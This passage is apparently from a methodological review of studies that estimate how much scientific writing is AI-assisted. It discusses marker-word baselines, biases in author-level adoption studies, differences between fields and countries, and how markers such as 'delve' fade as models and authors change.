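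They applied Liang and colleagues' method to each abstract separately, using older abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5 as reference text. They labelled a paper AI-assisted if the estimated share of AI-modified text in its abstract was above 10%, or about one sentence in a ten-sentence abstract.

An author counted as an "adopter" from the month of their first flagged abstract onward. The comparison group was authors with no flagged abstract by June 2024. After adoption, adopters' output rose relative to this group by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN.

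Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they will miss authors who use AI mainly outside the abstract. Their study puts those authors in the comparison group or dates their adoption too late, which would normally make the estimated effect of AI on output too small. Suppose chatbots raise output by 40%, and 30% of the comparison group are unrecognised users. The comparison group's output then rises by 12%, and the adopters appear to gain only 1.40/1.12 − 1, or 25%.

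One of their checks fits this explanation. When they raised the threshold from 10% to as high as 50%, which misses more AI use, the estimated effect shrank. Output also appeared to start rising before the supposed date of adoption, as one would expect if authors had been using chatbots for some time before the method detected it.

But the calculation wrongly assumes that the method is equally likely to miss every AI user. Authors who post more papers are more likely to be flagged because the method has more of their abstracts to check. Imagine two authors who both use chatbots and used to post four papers a year. In 2023, for reasons unrelated to AI, one posts six papers and the other posts one. If each abstract has a 20% chance of being flagged, the author with six papers has a 74% chance of being classified as an adopter, and the author with one paper has only a 20% chance. The study would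 tend to put the more productive author among the adopters and the other in the comparison group, and attribute to AI a difference that it did not cause.

This error makes the effect look too large. The researchers compare each author's output with their own earlier output, which removes permanent differences between prolific and less prolific scientists but not the effect of a busy or quiet year. They acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity, and they leave the month of the first flagged paper out of their overall estimates because every adopter posted something that month. However, an author who is posting few papers is still less likely to be flagged in any later month.

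In another check, they dropped authors whose abstracts had borderline scores, and the estimated effect rose slightly. They had expected this, because the remaining labels should be more accurate. But authors with many abstracts are more likely to have a borderline one, so the rule also removes more of them from the comparison group. This could raise the estimate even if the labels were no better. Applying the same labelling rule to years before ChatGPT would help estimate the bias, because any "effect" of adoption in those years would have to come from the method.

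Kusumegi and colleagues also checked whether abstracts are a good guide to the rest of the paper by scoring about 218,000 introductions from arXiv and 147,000 from bioRxiv. Abstract and introduction scores had a correlation of 0.59 on arXiv and 0.45 on bioRxiv, so abstract scores account for only about 35% of the variation in introduction scores on arXiv and 20% on bioRxiv. Abstract scores are good enough to compare large groups, but they will mislabel many individual authors.

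Introductions also had lower scores than abstracts, which the researchers take as a sign that AI use is easier to detect in abstracts. Part of the difference may come from their method, because they seem to have scored introductions with word frequencies learned from abstracts. If people naturally use words like "underscore" less often outside abstracts, an introduction will look more human whether or not AI wrote it. When the researchers used introductions instead to label bioRxiv authors as AI users, those authors' output still rose after they adopted AI, but by slightly less.

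Co-authorship leads to overcounting, because a flagged abstract marks every author of the paper as an adopter, including those who never worked on the text. Kusumegi and colleagues used the contribution statements in about 53,000 bioRxiv papers to identify who did the writing. A paper with ten authors had about six main writers on average. Restricting the adopters to main writers gave similar results, so this error probably does not explain the rise in output, though some main writers may not have used the chatbot either.

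## How vocabulary change within fields distorts the estimates

Searches of abstracts and full texts both depend on a baseline that researchers cannot observe and must predict from earlier years. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that mixture models and the overlap method have the same weakness, since they also rely on older text to represent current human writing.

### Ways to set the baseline

The simplest baseline is a word's frequency in one earlier year, such as the 2021 figure that Thelwall and Kousha used. Kobak and colleagues projected the change from 2021 to 2022 forward but ignored any fall, while Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a straight line to five years. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray projected the fastest yearly growth seen before ChatGPT.

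These rules can give very different results for the same word. The table uses a hypothetical word that appeared in 8% of abstracts in each of two fields in 2022. In the first field, the word was coming into fashion and nobody uses chatbots. In the second, it was going out of fashion and would have fallen to 6% by 2024, but chatbots raised it to 10%.

| | Field where the word was rising | Field where the word was falling |
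|---|---|---|
| Frequency in each year, 2018–2022 | 4%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% | 12%, 11%, 10%, 9%, 8% |
| 2024 frequency without chatbots | 12% | 6% |
| Observed 2024 frequency | 12% | 10% |
| True excess | 0 points | 4 points |
| Excess over the 2021 frequency | 6 points | 1 point |
| Excess over the two-year extrapolation | 0 points | 2 points |
| Excess over the five-year line | 2.6 points | 4 points |
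| Excess over the fastest earlier growth | −2.2 points | 3.3 points |

The single-year baseline produces an estimate of six points of AI use in a field that has none and misses three of the four points in the other. The two-year rule gives the correct figure for the field where the word was rising, because its use kept growing at the latest pace. The five-year line gives the correct figure for the field where the word was falling, because the decline was steady. Gray's rule gives too low a figure in both fields, so its estimates are still valid minimums. If the fields are the same size, the word's combined frequency is 8% in both 2018 and 2022, so an analyst who looked only at the whole collection could easily conclude that there was no trend to correct for.

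Gray's caution noticeably lowered his estimate. For articles containing at least two of eight marker words, he allowed for growth of 11.5% a year and estimated that 12.2% of 2024 articles were above the trend. If he had assumed no growth after 2022, the same counts would have given about 15%.

Fitting the baseline to more years reduces the influence of chance. In Lee's tests on Korean abstracts from before ChatGPT, when the baseline was projected two years ahead, the largest false gap for a single word was 1.4 to 3.7 points with a baseline fitted to two years, 1.2 to 2.2 points with three years, and 1.3 points with four. But a longer baseline also includes years when the trend may have been different, which is why the five-year line gives a wrong estimate for the rising word in the table.

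The choice of baseline matters most when AI use is low. Lee also looked for the single Korean word with the largest excess in each year. For 2024, the two-year rule gave an excess of 4.4 points, and a baseline fixed at the 2018–2022 average gave 7.5, or 70% more. For 2026, when the signal was much stronger, the two-year rule gave 16.8 points and the fixed baseline gave 19.5, only 16% more.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

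The longest series comes from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* analysed 14,262 papers from the conference's 44 proceedings between 1982 and 2026. The researchers searched the titles for 15 verbs that earlier work had linked to chatbots. From 1990 to 2018, the median share of titles with at least one of these verbs was 1.6%. The share reached 5.4% in 2020, 6.0% in 2021 and 14.7% in 2025.

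Nobody could have used ChatGPT to write the 2020 and 2021 papers. CHI authors could first have used it for papers submitted in September 2023, for the 2024 conference. The excess in 2025 is 13.1 points when measured against the long-run median, but 8.7 points when measured against the 2021 share. If the verbs would have kept spreading without chatbots, even 8.7 is too high.

The body text also started to change early. Average word length had stayed about the same for four decades, and the researchers estimate with a statistical model that it began to rise in 2021 or 2022. They conclude that language models accelerated a change that was already under way. Most of the increase came after 2023. The average word had 5.3 letters in 2020, 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026.

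The early changes have several possible causes. The conference grew from 746 papers in 2021 to 1,703 in 2026, with many new authors and far more work on AI. It also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, although the shift to longer words was about the same in short and long papers. These causes do not easily explain the sudden rise of the best-known marker words. Eleven of 17 such words more than doubled in frequency in the body text between 2021–2022 and 2024, while five ordinary connecting words stayed level or declined.

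Trends in civil engineering were slower. The abstracts that Sanger and Maurer studied grew from about 150 words in 2000 to 200 in 2025, which gave every word more chances to appear. A trend line accounts for this only if the growth is steady.

The false flags from their test for individual abstracts also increased slowly before ChatGPT. If the trend from 2018 to 2022 had continued, the test would have flagged about 2% of abstracts in 2025, but it flagged 18.8%. New research topics did not cause such large jumps in the frequency of single words either. "Sustainable" and "underscore" had similar expected frequencies, but "sustainable" was never more than 96% above its trend in any year, while "underscore" was about 2,600% above its trend in 2025.

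Comparing a marker word with an older near-synonym is another way to check for general changes, such as longer abstracts. Kousha and Thelwall did this with the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers in Scopus. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of papers with "delve" rose by 1,360%, compared with 9% for "investigate". Longer abstracts would have made both words more common, so they cannot explain the difference.

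Some of the other pairs are less convincing. "Highlight" was the comparison word for "underscore", but its share rose from 5.1% to 9.4%. That is a larger rise in percentage points than for "underscore", which went from 0.3% to 2.9%. Chatbots probably favour "highlight" too, which makes it a poor control.

### Words that are ordinary in one field

A word can be a sign of AI use in one field and a normal term in another. Kousha and Thelwall note that psychologists write about "heightened anxiety" and that "foster" is common in education and social work. "Tapestry" is on many lists of chatbot words, but its use in CHI conference papers peaked in 1995, when researchers were studying a recommendation system of that name.

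Fields differ in how often they use marker words without AI, so current frequencies are a poor way to rank fields by AI use. Gray describes a 2025 study by Cunningham which found that these words were considerably more common in business abstracts before ChatGPT than they are in most other fields now. Ranking fields by current frequency would put business near the top even if no business researcher had ever used a chatbot.

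Growth rates have the opposite problem, because they are inflated in fields where the word used to be rare. In Scopus, "underscore" was about 34 times as common in 2024 as in 2022 in mathematics, but only 15 times as common in environmental science. The gap was 1.2 percentage points in mathematics and 3.6 in environmental science, so environmental science has the higher minimum estimate of AI use despite its slower growth.

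Lee found a similar reversal in Korean abstracts, using 11 marker words. Between 2019 and 2026, the share of natural science abstracts with at least one of these words rose from 13% to 52%, almost fourfold. In business and economics it rose from 31% to 72%, which is a smaller multiple but a slightly larger increase in percentage points.

Gray compared how common articles with two marker words were in 2024 with their 2016–2022 average in 22 broad fields. They were 3.7 times as common in engineering, 3.2 times in the physical sciences and 2.9 times in computing. The ratio was lowest in philosophy, history and law, at 1.3.

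Marker words were already becoming less common in those three fields before ChatGPT, so the figure of 1.3 understates the change. Suppose articles containing them averaged 10% of a field's output from 2016 to 2022, but the share was falling and would have reached 8% by 2024. If the actual share is 13%, it is 1.3 times the old average but 1.6 times the 8% expected from the trend. The humanities may still use less AI than engineering, but the difference is smaller than Gray's multiples suggest.

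### Why the gaps differ between groups

The minimum estimates differ even more when researchers divide the papers by country or journal. Kobak and colleagues applied their two sets of marker words to many groups of PubMed abstracts:

| Group of 2024 abstracts | Minimum share with AI assistance |
|---|---|
| All PubMed | 13.5% |
| Authors in the United Kingdom or Australia | about 5% |
| Authors in China, South Korea or Taiwan | about 20% |
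| Computation and bioinformatics | about 20% |
| *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* | 7% |
| All journals of the publisher MDPI | 21% |
| *Sensors*, an MDPI journal | 25% |
| Authors in South Korea, published in *Sensors* | 34% |
| Authors in China, in computation | 41% |

Holzwarth and colleagues found a similar order with their own method. Their estimates for full papers in 2025 were 85% for South Korea, 82% for China, 80% for Taiwan and 28% for the United Kingdom.

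The obvious explanation is that some groups use chatbots more. Authors whose first language is not English gain more from help writing in English, and computer scientists knew the technology early. Kobak and colleagues also suggest that journals with quick or simplified review may attract authors who use chatbots to write low-effort articles.

Journal policy can't fully explain the variation in usage, because it also seems to occur within a single publisher. For each large MDPI journal, Thelwall and Kousha averaged the increases in 80 terms across the full texts. Between 2021 and 2025, the average rise was 2 percentage points in *Universe* and 12 in *Information*.

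Publication delay could account for much of the difference between some fields. Gray notes that authors may have written a journal article six to twelve months before it appears, but a preprint only a few weeks before. Such delays matter because AI use has grown so quickly. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for full papers rose from 52% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, so a field that adopted chatbots at the average pace but took a year longer to publish would have been at 52% in 2025. This may be why Gray found no unusual rise in psychology until 2024. Delay does not explain the results for mathematics, which is known for slow publication but still has a high rate of marker words.

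Delay is a weaker explanation for the differences between countries. The United Kingdom's 28% in 2025 is far below even the 2024 figure for all papers, and British and Korean researchers publish in many of the same international journals. Most of the Korean articles in Lee's data also have an English abstract, and marker words increased in the English abstracts in 2023 but in the Korean ones only in late 2024. Both abstracts belong to the same article and have the same delay, so the later start must have another cause, such as authors asking chatbots for help with English first.

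Editing could matter too, because native speakers may delete more of a chatbot's unnatural words. Kobak and colleagues argue that the true share across biomedicine may therefore be closer to the highest minimum estimates they found, which are above 30%. That would follow if most groups used chatbots about equally and differed mainly in how well they edited the output. But a group can also have a high minimum because its authors use chatbots more. Picking the highest estimates from many groups also tends to favor those where the baseline happened to be too low.

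Different baselines can produce different gaps even when two groups use AI equally. Suppose half of the abstracts in each group are AI-assisted, and 90% of those contain a word from the marker set. If the baseline is 20% in one group and 60% in the other, the gaps are 35 and 15 percentage points. The second group has a smaller gap because many of its authors already used the words.

Holzwarth and colleagues divide each gap by the share of human texts expected to lack the words. Doing the same here gives 44% and 38%, which removes most of the difference. Even with this correction, their estimate for mainly English-speaking countries is about half their estimate for the rest of the world. Ordinary differences in vocabulary are therefore unlikely to explain all of the difference between countries, and a large part of it is probably a real difference in AI use.

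Comparisons between small fields are less secure. Sanger and Maurer's test flagged 34.6% of abstracts in construction journals in 2025 but only 12.9% in geotechnical journals, which cover soil and rock. The 95% confidence intervals in their table overlap slightly, running from 16.2% to 41.9% for construction and from 8.2% to 16.4% for geotechnical journals. Yet they say the intervals do not overlap and therefore call the difference statistically significant. The test also uses the same marker words for every discipline, and the researchers acknowledge that some disciplines may have used those words more often to begin with.

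### When people adopt the vocabulary themselves

Yakura and colleagues studied speech to find out whether people copy words like "delve" from chatbots, because a chatbot can't edit words as people say them. According to Lee, they analysed hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common after its release. They estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, which combines other series that had followed a similar course. Some speakers may have been reading from AI-assisted notes, but the result suggests that chatbots also influence how people talk.

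The same copying in writing could push the supposed minimum estimate above the true share of AI use. Kobak and colleagues hypothesize that this effect is much smaller and slower than that of direct AI use, but they did not measure it.

An estimate based on a single marker word is usually so far below the true share of AI-assisted abstracts that human writers would have to copy the word very widely to push the estimate above that share. Suppose 20% of abstracts are AI-assisted, and a word appears in 40% of those and used to appear in 10% of human-written ones. If the human rate stays at 10%, the word appears in 16% of all abstracts, 6 points above its old rate, so the minimum estimate is 6%. If copying raises the human rate to 12%, the estimate rises to 7.6%, still far below 20%. The estimate would exceed the true share only if the human rate rose above 27.5%.

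Holzwarth and colleagues' formula leaves much less room for error, because it magnifies small inaccuracies in the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 84%, half of all papers are AI-assisted, and every one of those contains a word from the set. If human writers copied these words enough to raise their own rate by two points, the estimate would rise from the correct 50% to 56%.

The cause of a word's excess use can be hard to identify. The Korean word *gujojeok* ("structural"), for example, appeared in 15.1% of abstracts in 2026, compared with an expected 2.5%. But when Lee had five language models write, edit, translate or rewrite abstracts in 16 set-ups, the word appeared in no more than 6% of the abstracts from any set-up. If authors had used only these models and prompts, the word could not have reached 15%, even if every abstract had been AI-assisted.

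Authors may have used other models or prompts, picked up the word from each other, or started to study subjects that call for it. The word still set the minimum estimate of 18% for law and public administration, because it had the largest excess of any marker Lee tracked there. Most of Lee's other markers fit the models better. In normal-length abstracts from one 2026 model, only three of 27 rising words were clearly less common than in real abstracts from that year.

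The argument that people change their vocabulary slowly was strongest for 2023 and 2024, when most authors had read little AI-assisted prose. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier trend becomes a less reliable guide as people see more AI-assisted prose. If the excess cannot be attributed to AI use, Lee's minimum applies only to the share of abstracts whose wording departs from that trend, whether the words came from a model or a person.

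## How marker words lose their value over time

Human writers who copy a marker word raise its frequency in text written without AI. The word's frequency in AI-assisted text, p_LLM, also changes, and it seems to have dropped sharply for some of the best-known markers. AI companies release new models that use other words more often, and authors delete words that readers associate with chatbots or tell the chatbot not to use them.

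A falling p_LLM can hide growth in AI use. For example, a word might appear in 2% of abstracts written without AI. If 40% of abstracts are AI-assisted one year and 30% of those contain the word, it appears in 13.2% of abstracts overall, a gap of 11.2 points from the human rate. Two years later, 60% are AI-assisted, but only 15% of those contain the word. It now appears in 9.8% of abstracts overall, a gap of 7.8 points.

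AI use has grown by half while the measured gap has shrunk by 30%. Both gaps are still valid minimums, but reading them as a trend would wrongly suggest that authors were using chatbots less. The gap would have stayed the same only if the word had appeared in about 21% of the later year's AI-assisted abstracts.

### The fall of "delve"

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words month by month in the 1.29 million abstracts submitted to arXiv between 2018 and 2024. In March and April 2024, Liang and colleagues published two papers that named words such as "intricate", "meticulous", "realm" and "showcasing" as signs of ChatGPT. These words began to appear less often that April. The use of "delve" peaked in the first three months of that year.

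The use of "significant" and "additionally" kept rising, although Geng and Trotta had linked both words to ChatGPT that April. The two researchers suggest that such ordinary words do not make readers suspicious. Their paper had also attracted less attention, with 11 citations compared with 87 and 58 for the other two.

Other researchers had attributed the decline in the use of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a drop caused by the new model would have come later. This is good evidence that authors' behaviour started the decline, but the change of model could still have added to it after May.

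Authors can reduce their use of these words by changing the prompt instead of editing by hand. Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o-mini revise real abstracts, once with a plain request and once with an added instruction not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". The instruction made the words less frequent but did not eliminate them. A single sentence in a prompt can therefore lower p_LLM even if the model stays the same.

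### New models with new habits

*Beyond Via* provides more direct evidence that the models changed too. The researchers gave the same 2,000 abstracts from 2022 to older and newer models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic, with the same prompts. The newer models used "delve" and "intricate" far less often than the older ones. No author was trying to avoid suspicion in this experiment, so the difference must come from the models.

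Some plainer words have become less common and then more common, or the reverse. "Together" became less common in real arXiv abstracts and then rose quickly, which matches older models' underuse of the word and newer models' overuse of it. Authors had no obvious reason to avoid such an ordinary word and then take it up again. "Furthermore" rose sharply and then returned to roughly its earlier trend. Every model in the experiment except GPT-5 nano strongly overused it, so the researchers suggest that authors may have moved to models like GPT-5 nano.

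New markers also appear, and they can be phrases as well as single words. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing. Its rate rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026, and was even higher in papers that the researchers generated with GPT models from real titles and abstracts. Comparing two years cannot show how much of the rise would have happened without AI, but a sevenfold increase in such a common phrase is hard to explain by fashion alone.

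Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They expect that if developers corrected only this phrase, models would express the same kind of contrast differently. A list of marker words from 2024 would miss both the phrase and its replacement.

### How many markers have faded

In the MDPI full texts that Thelwall and Kousha searched, 30 of the 80 terms became less common between 2024 and 2025. Others continued to spread:

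| Share of articles containing the word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| meticulously | 0.3% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| crucial | 30.0% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| underscores | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |

A one-year fall is weak evidence by itself, because 61 of the 80 terms also became less common between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any influence. Nearly all of those falls were smaller than one percentage point, though. The frequency of "delve" fell by more than half in a year, which is much more striking.

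Publicity alone does not easily explain the trend in "underscores", which kept rising even though it was also among the best-known markers by 2024. Authors may be less wary of it, or their models may still produce it often enough to outweigh the authors' deletions.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* found the same split a year later. In the conference's papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. By 2026, six of the 17 marker words were still used at more than double their old rate, down from 11 in 2024. The researchers conclude that a list validated on 2024 data has a "short shelf life".

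Both studies used words that earlier researchers had already identified, and often publicised, as markers. Bekkerman and colleagues avoided this selection in their study of 2.5 million full papers. They drew their 14,484 words from a list of the 20,000 most common in English. For each one they calculated the number of uses per million words in every year from 2015 to 2025, then fitted two straight lines that meet in 2022:

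frequency = a + b₁ × (year − 2015) + b₂ × max(0, year − 2022)

Here b₁ is the yearly change up to 2022, and b₂ is how much that rate changed afterwards. If a word gained 2 uses per million each year before 2022 and 10 each year afterwards, its b₂ is 8. The formula therefore accounts for words that were already spreading before ChatGPT.

The researchers found 796 words that surged, such as "establish" and "emphasize", and 199 that declined, including "good" and "happen". Another 71, including "delve", "realm" and "intricate", rose and then dropped. Only 8% of the 867 words that rose had fallen back by 2025, whereas 38% of Thelwall and Kousha's terms fell in the last year. The two studies define a fall differently, but the contrast suggests that well-known markers decline much faster than obscure ones.

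These counts are approximate. The second line is straight and covers only three years after 2022, so its slope alone can't show whether a word is still rising or peaked in 2024. A test at the 1% level would also find a change in about 145 of the 14,484 words by chance, even if word use had not changed. New research topics could explain other changes.

### Choosing new words each year

If old markers fade, researchers can select new ones. In their 2024 study, Geng and Trotta recommended choosing words more adaptively. Lee did this for Korean abstracts by repeating the search every year. Among words at least 1.5 times as common as expected, the one with the largest gap between actual and expected frequency was "contribute" in 2024 (3.5 points), "in particular" in 2025 (10.5 points) and "suggest" in 2026 (16.1 points). The set of markers grew from six words to 38 and then 47.

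Choosing new markers each year keeps the minimum from becoming needlessly low, but it makes the years harder to compare. Lee's minimum rose from 7.8% to 33.0% over this period, and some of that rise could come from having more and better markers. Even if AI use had stayed at 50%, replacing a set of markers that is 16 percentage points more common in AI-assisted text with one that is 40 points more common would raise the minimum from 8% to 20%.

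In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray used a simpler form of selection, leaving out words whose trends Geng and Trotta had reported changed direction after March 2024. This was sensible for estimating AI use in 2024. But the continued growth of the remaining words is not evidence that markers in general keep their value, because he chose words whose use had not declined.

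### Large sets of common words

A large set of marker words depends less on any single word. Suppose that 60% of texts are AI-assisted, and that each of 40 words appears independently in 4% of human texts and 15% of AI-assisted ones. The share of all texts containing a given word is then 6.6 points higher than the share of human texts containing it. If the 15% falls to 7.5% for every word, this gap shrinks to 2.1 points, a loss of about two-thirds. The corresponding gap for texts containing at least one of the 40 words shrinks only from 11.6 points to 9.1, because 96% of AI-assisted texts still contain at least one.

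This may explain why Holzwarth and colleagues found rising AI use throughout 2025 with a list of 379 words selected from 2024 abstracts. In the example above, the estimate from their tighter formula would still fall from 60% to 46%. They also chose the size of each set to give the highest estimate for 2025, then used the same sets for other years. Different sets might have given higher estimates for 2023 and 2024, so they may have somewhat overstated the growth since then.

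*Beyond Via* estimates both the total amount of AI text and how much came from each model. For each word, the researchers divide the observed frequency by the frequency expected from the earlier trend. They then look for the shares of human text and of each model's text that best reproduce these ratios across 2,741 fairly common words.

Suppose an old model uses word A ten times as often as people do, a new model uses word B four times as often, and each uses the other word at the human rate. If 40% of text comes from the old model, A is 4.6 times as common as in human writing and B is unchanged. If 10% later comes from the old model and 50% from the new one, A falls to 1.9 times its human rate and B rises to 2.5 times. An estimate based on A alone would show AI use falling from 40% to 10%, but an estimate based on both words would show it rising to 60%.

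In the real data, the estimated share of text resembling GPT-3.5's first rose and then fell. However, the method needs sample text from every model that authors commonly use, and different models produce similar text. The researchers trained classifiers to identify which of four model families had revised an abstract, and the classifiers were right only about 60% of the time. The estimate of total AI use is therefore probably more reliable than the estimates for individual models.

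### Words that models avoid

Geng and Trotta also recommend tracking words that models use less than people do, such as "is" and "are". An author can search a draft for "delve" and delete it, but Gray points out that it is harder to add missing words naturally.

A word that becomes less common can give a minimum estimate in the same way as one that becomes more common. The drop below the baseline, p_human − q, equals β × (p_human − p_LLM), so it cannot exceed β. Dividing the drop by p_human gives a tighter minimum, as long as authors who use chatbots would not otherwise have used the word more than other authors.

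A minimum estimate based on a marker word can depend heavily on the baseline. "Thus" appeared in 58.6% of MDPI articles in 2021 and 52.8% in 2025. With the 2021 figure as the baseline, the drop gives a minimum of 5.8%, or 9.9% when divided by that figure. But the word had already fallen by 1.5 points between 2021 and 2022. At that pace, it would have reached 52.6% by 2025 without chatbots, and the minimum would be zero.

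The most common words are also difficult to use as markers. *Beyond Via* found that "the" and "of" have become less frequent in arXiv abstracts and that most models use them less than people do. Almost every abstract still contains both words, so their document frequency hardly changes and researchers have to count individual uses instead. Authors can also use fewer of these words for reasons unrelated to AI, for example by writing "user interface adaptation" where they once wrote "adaptation of the user interface".

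Gray's method counts papers that contain at least one word from a group, so it cannot use avoided words together with rising ones. Methods that compare the frequencies of many words, such as the one in *Beyond Via*, can combine both.

### Reading a trend from a fixed list

Researchers who use a fixed list count the same words every year, but the link between those words and AI use can change. If the gap rises from 5 to 20 points and the baseline is right, AI use is now at least 20%. It could already have been that high in the earlier year if models or authors used the words less then. If the gap then falls to 10 points, AI use may have fallen, stayed the same or grown. The direction of the trend is clear only if other evidence shows that p_LLM has stayed about the same.

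Naser (2026) encountered this problem in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, a study of 221,425 abstracts of successful grant applications from late 2017 to mid-2026. The funders were the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Naser measured how often 68 markers taken from earlier studies appeared per 100,000 words. After ChatGPT's release, the average rate rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI, while abstracts and sentences stayed about the same length.

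By the most recent quarters of 2026, the rates at NSF and UKRI had fallen well below their 2024–2025 peaks, but the rate at NIH was still climbing. Naser lists several possible causes, which cannot be told apart with the data: newer models that use fewer of the markers, researchers who avoid them, a different mix of disciplines, changes in how agencies edit abstracts, and incomplete data for the latest quarters.

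Applicants to all three agencies can use the same models, so new models alone do not easily explain the divergence, unless NIH's recent awards came from older proposals. Counting newer markers such as "rather than" in the same abstracts would help test this. If the newer markers became more common at NSF and UKRI while the 68 older ones declined, applicants there would probably still be using chatbots.
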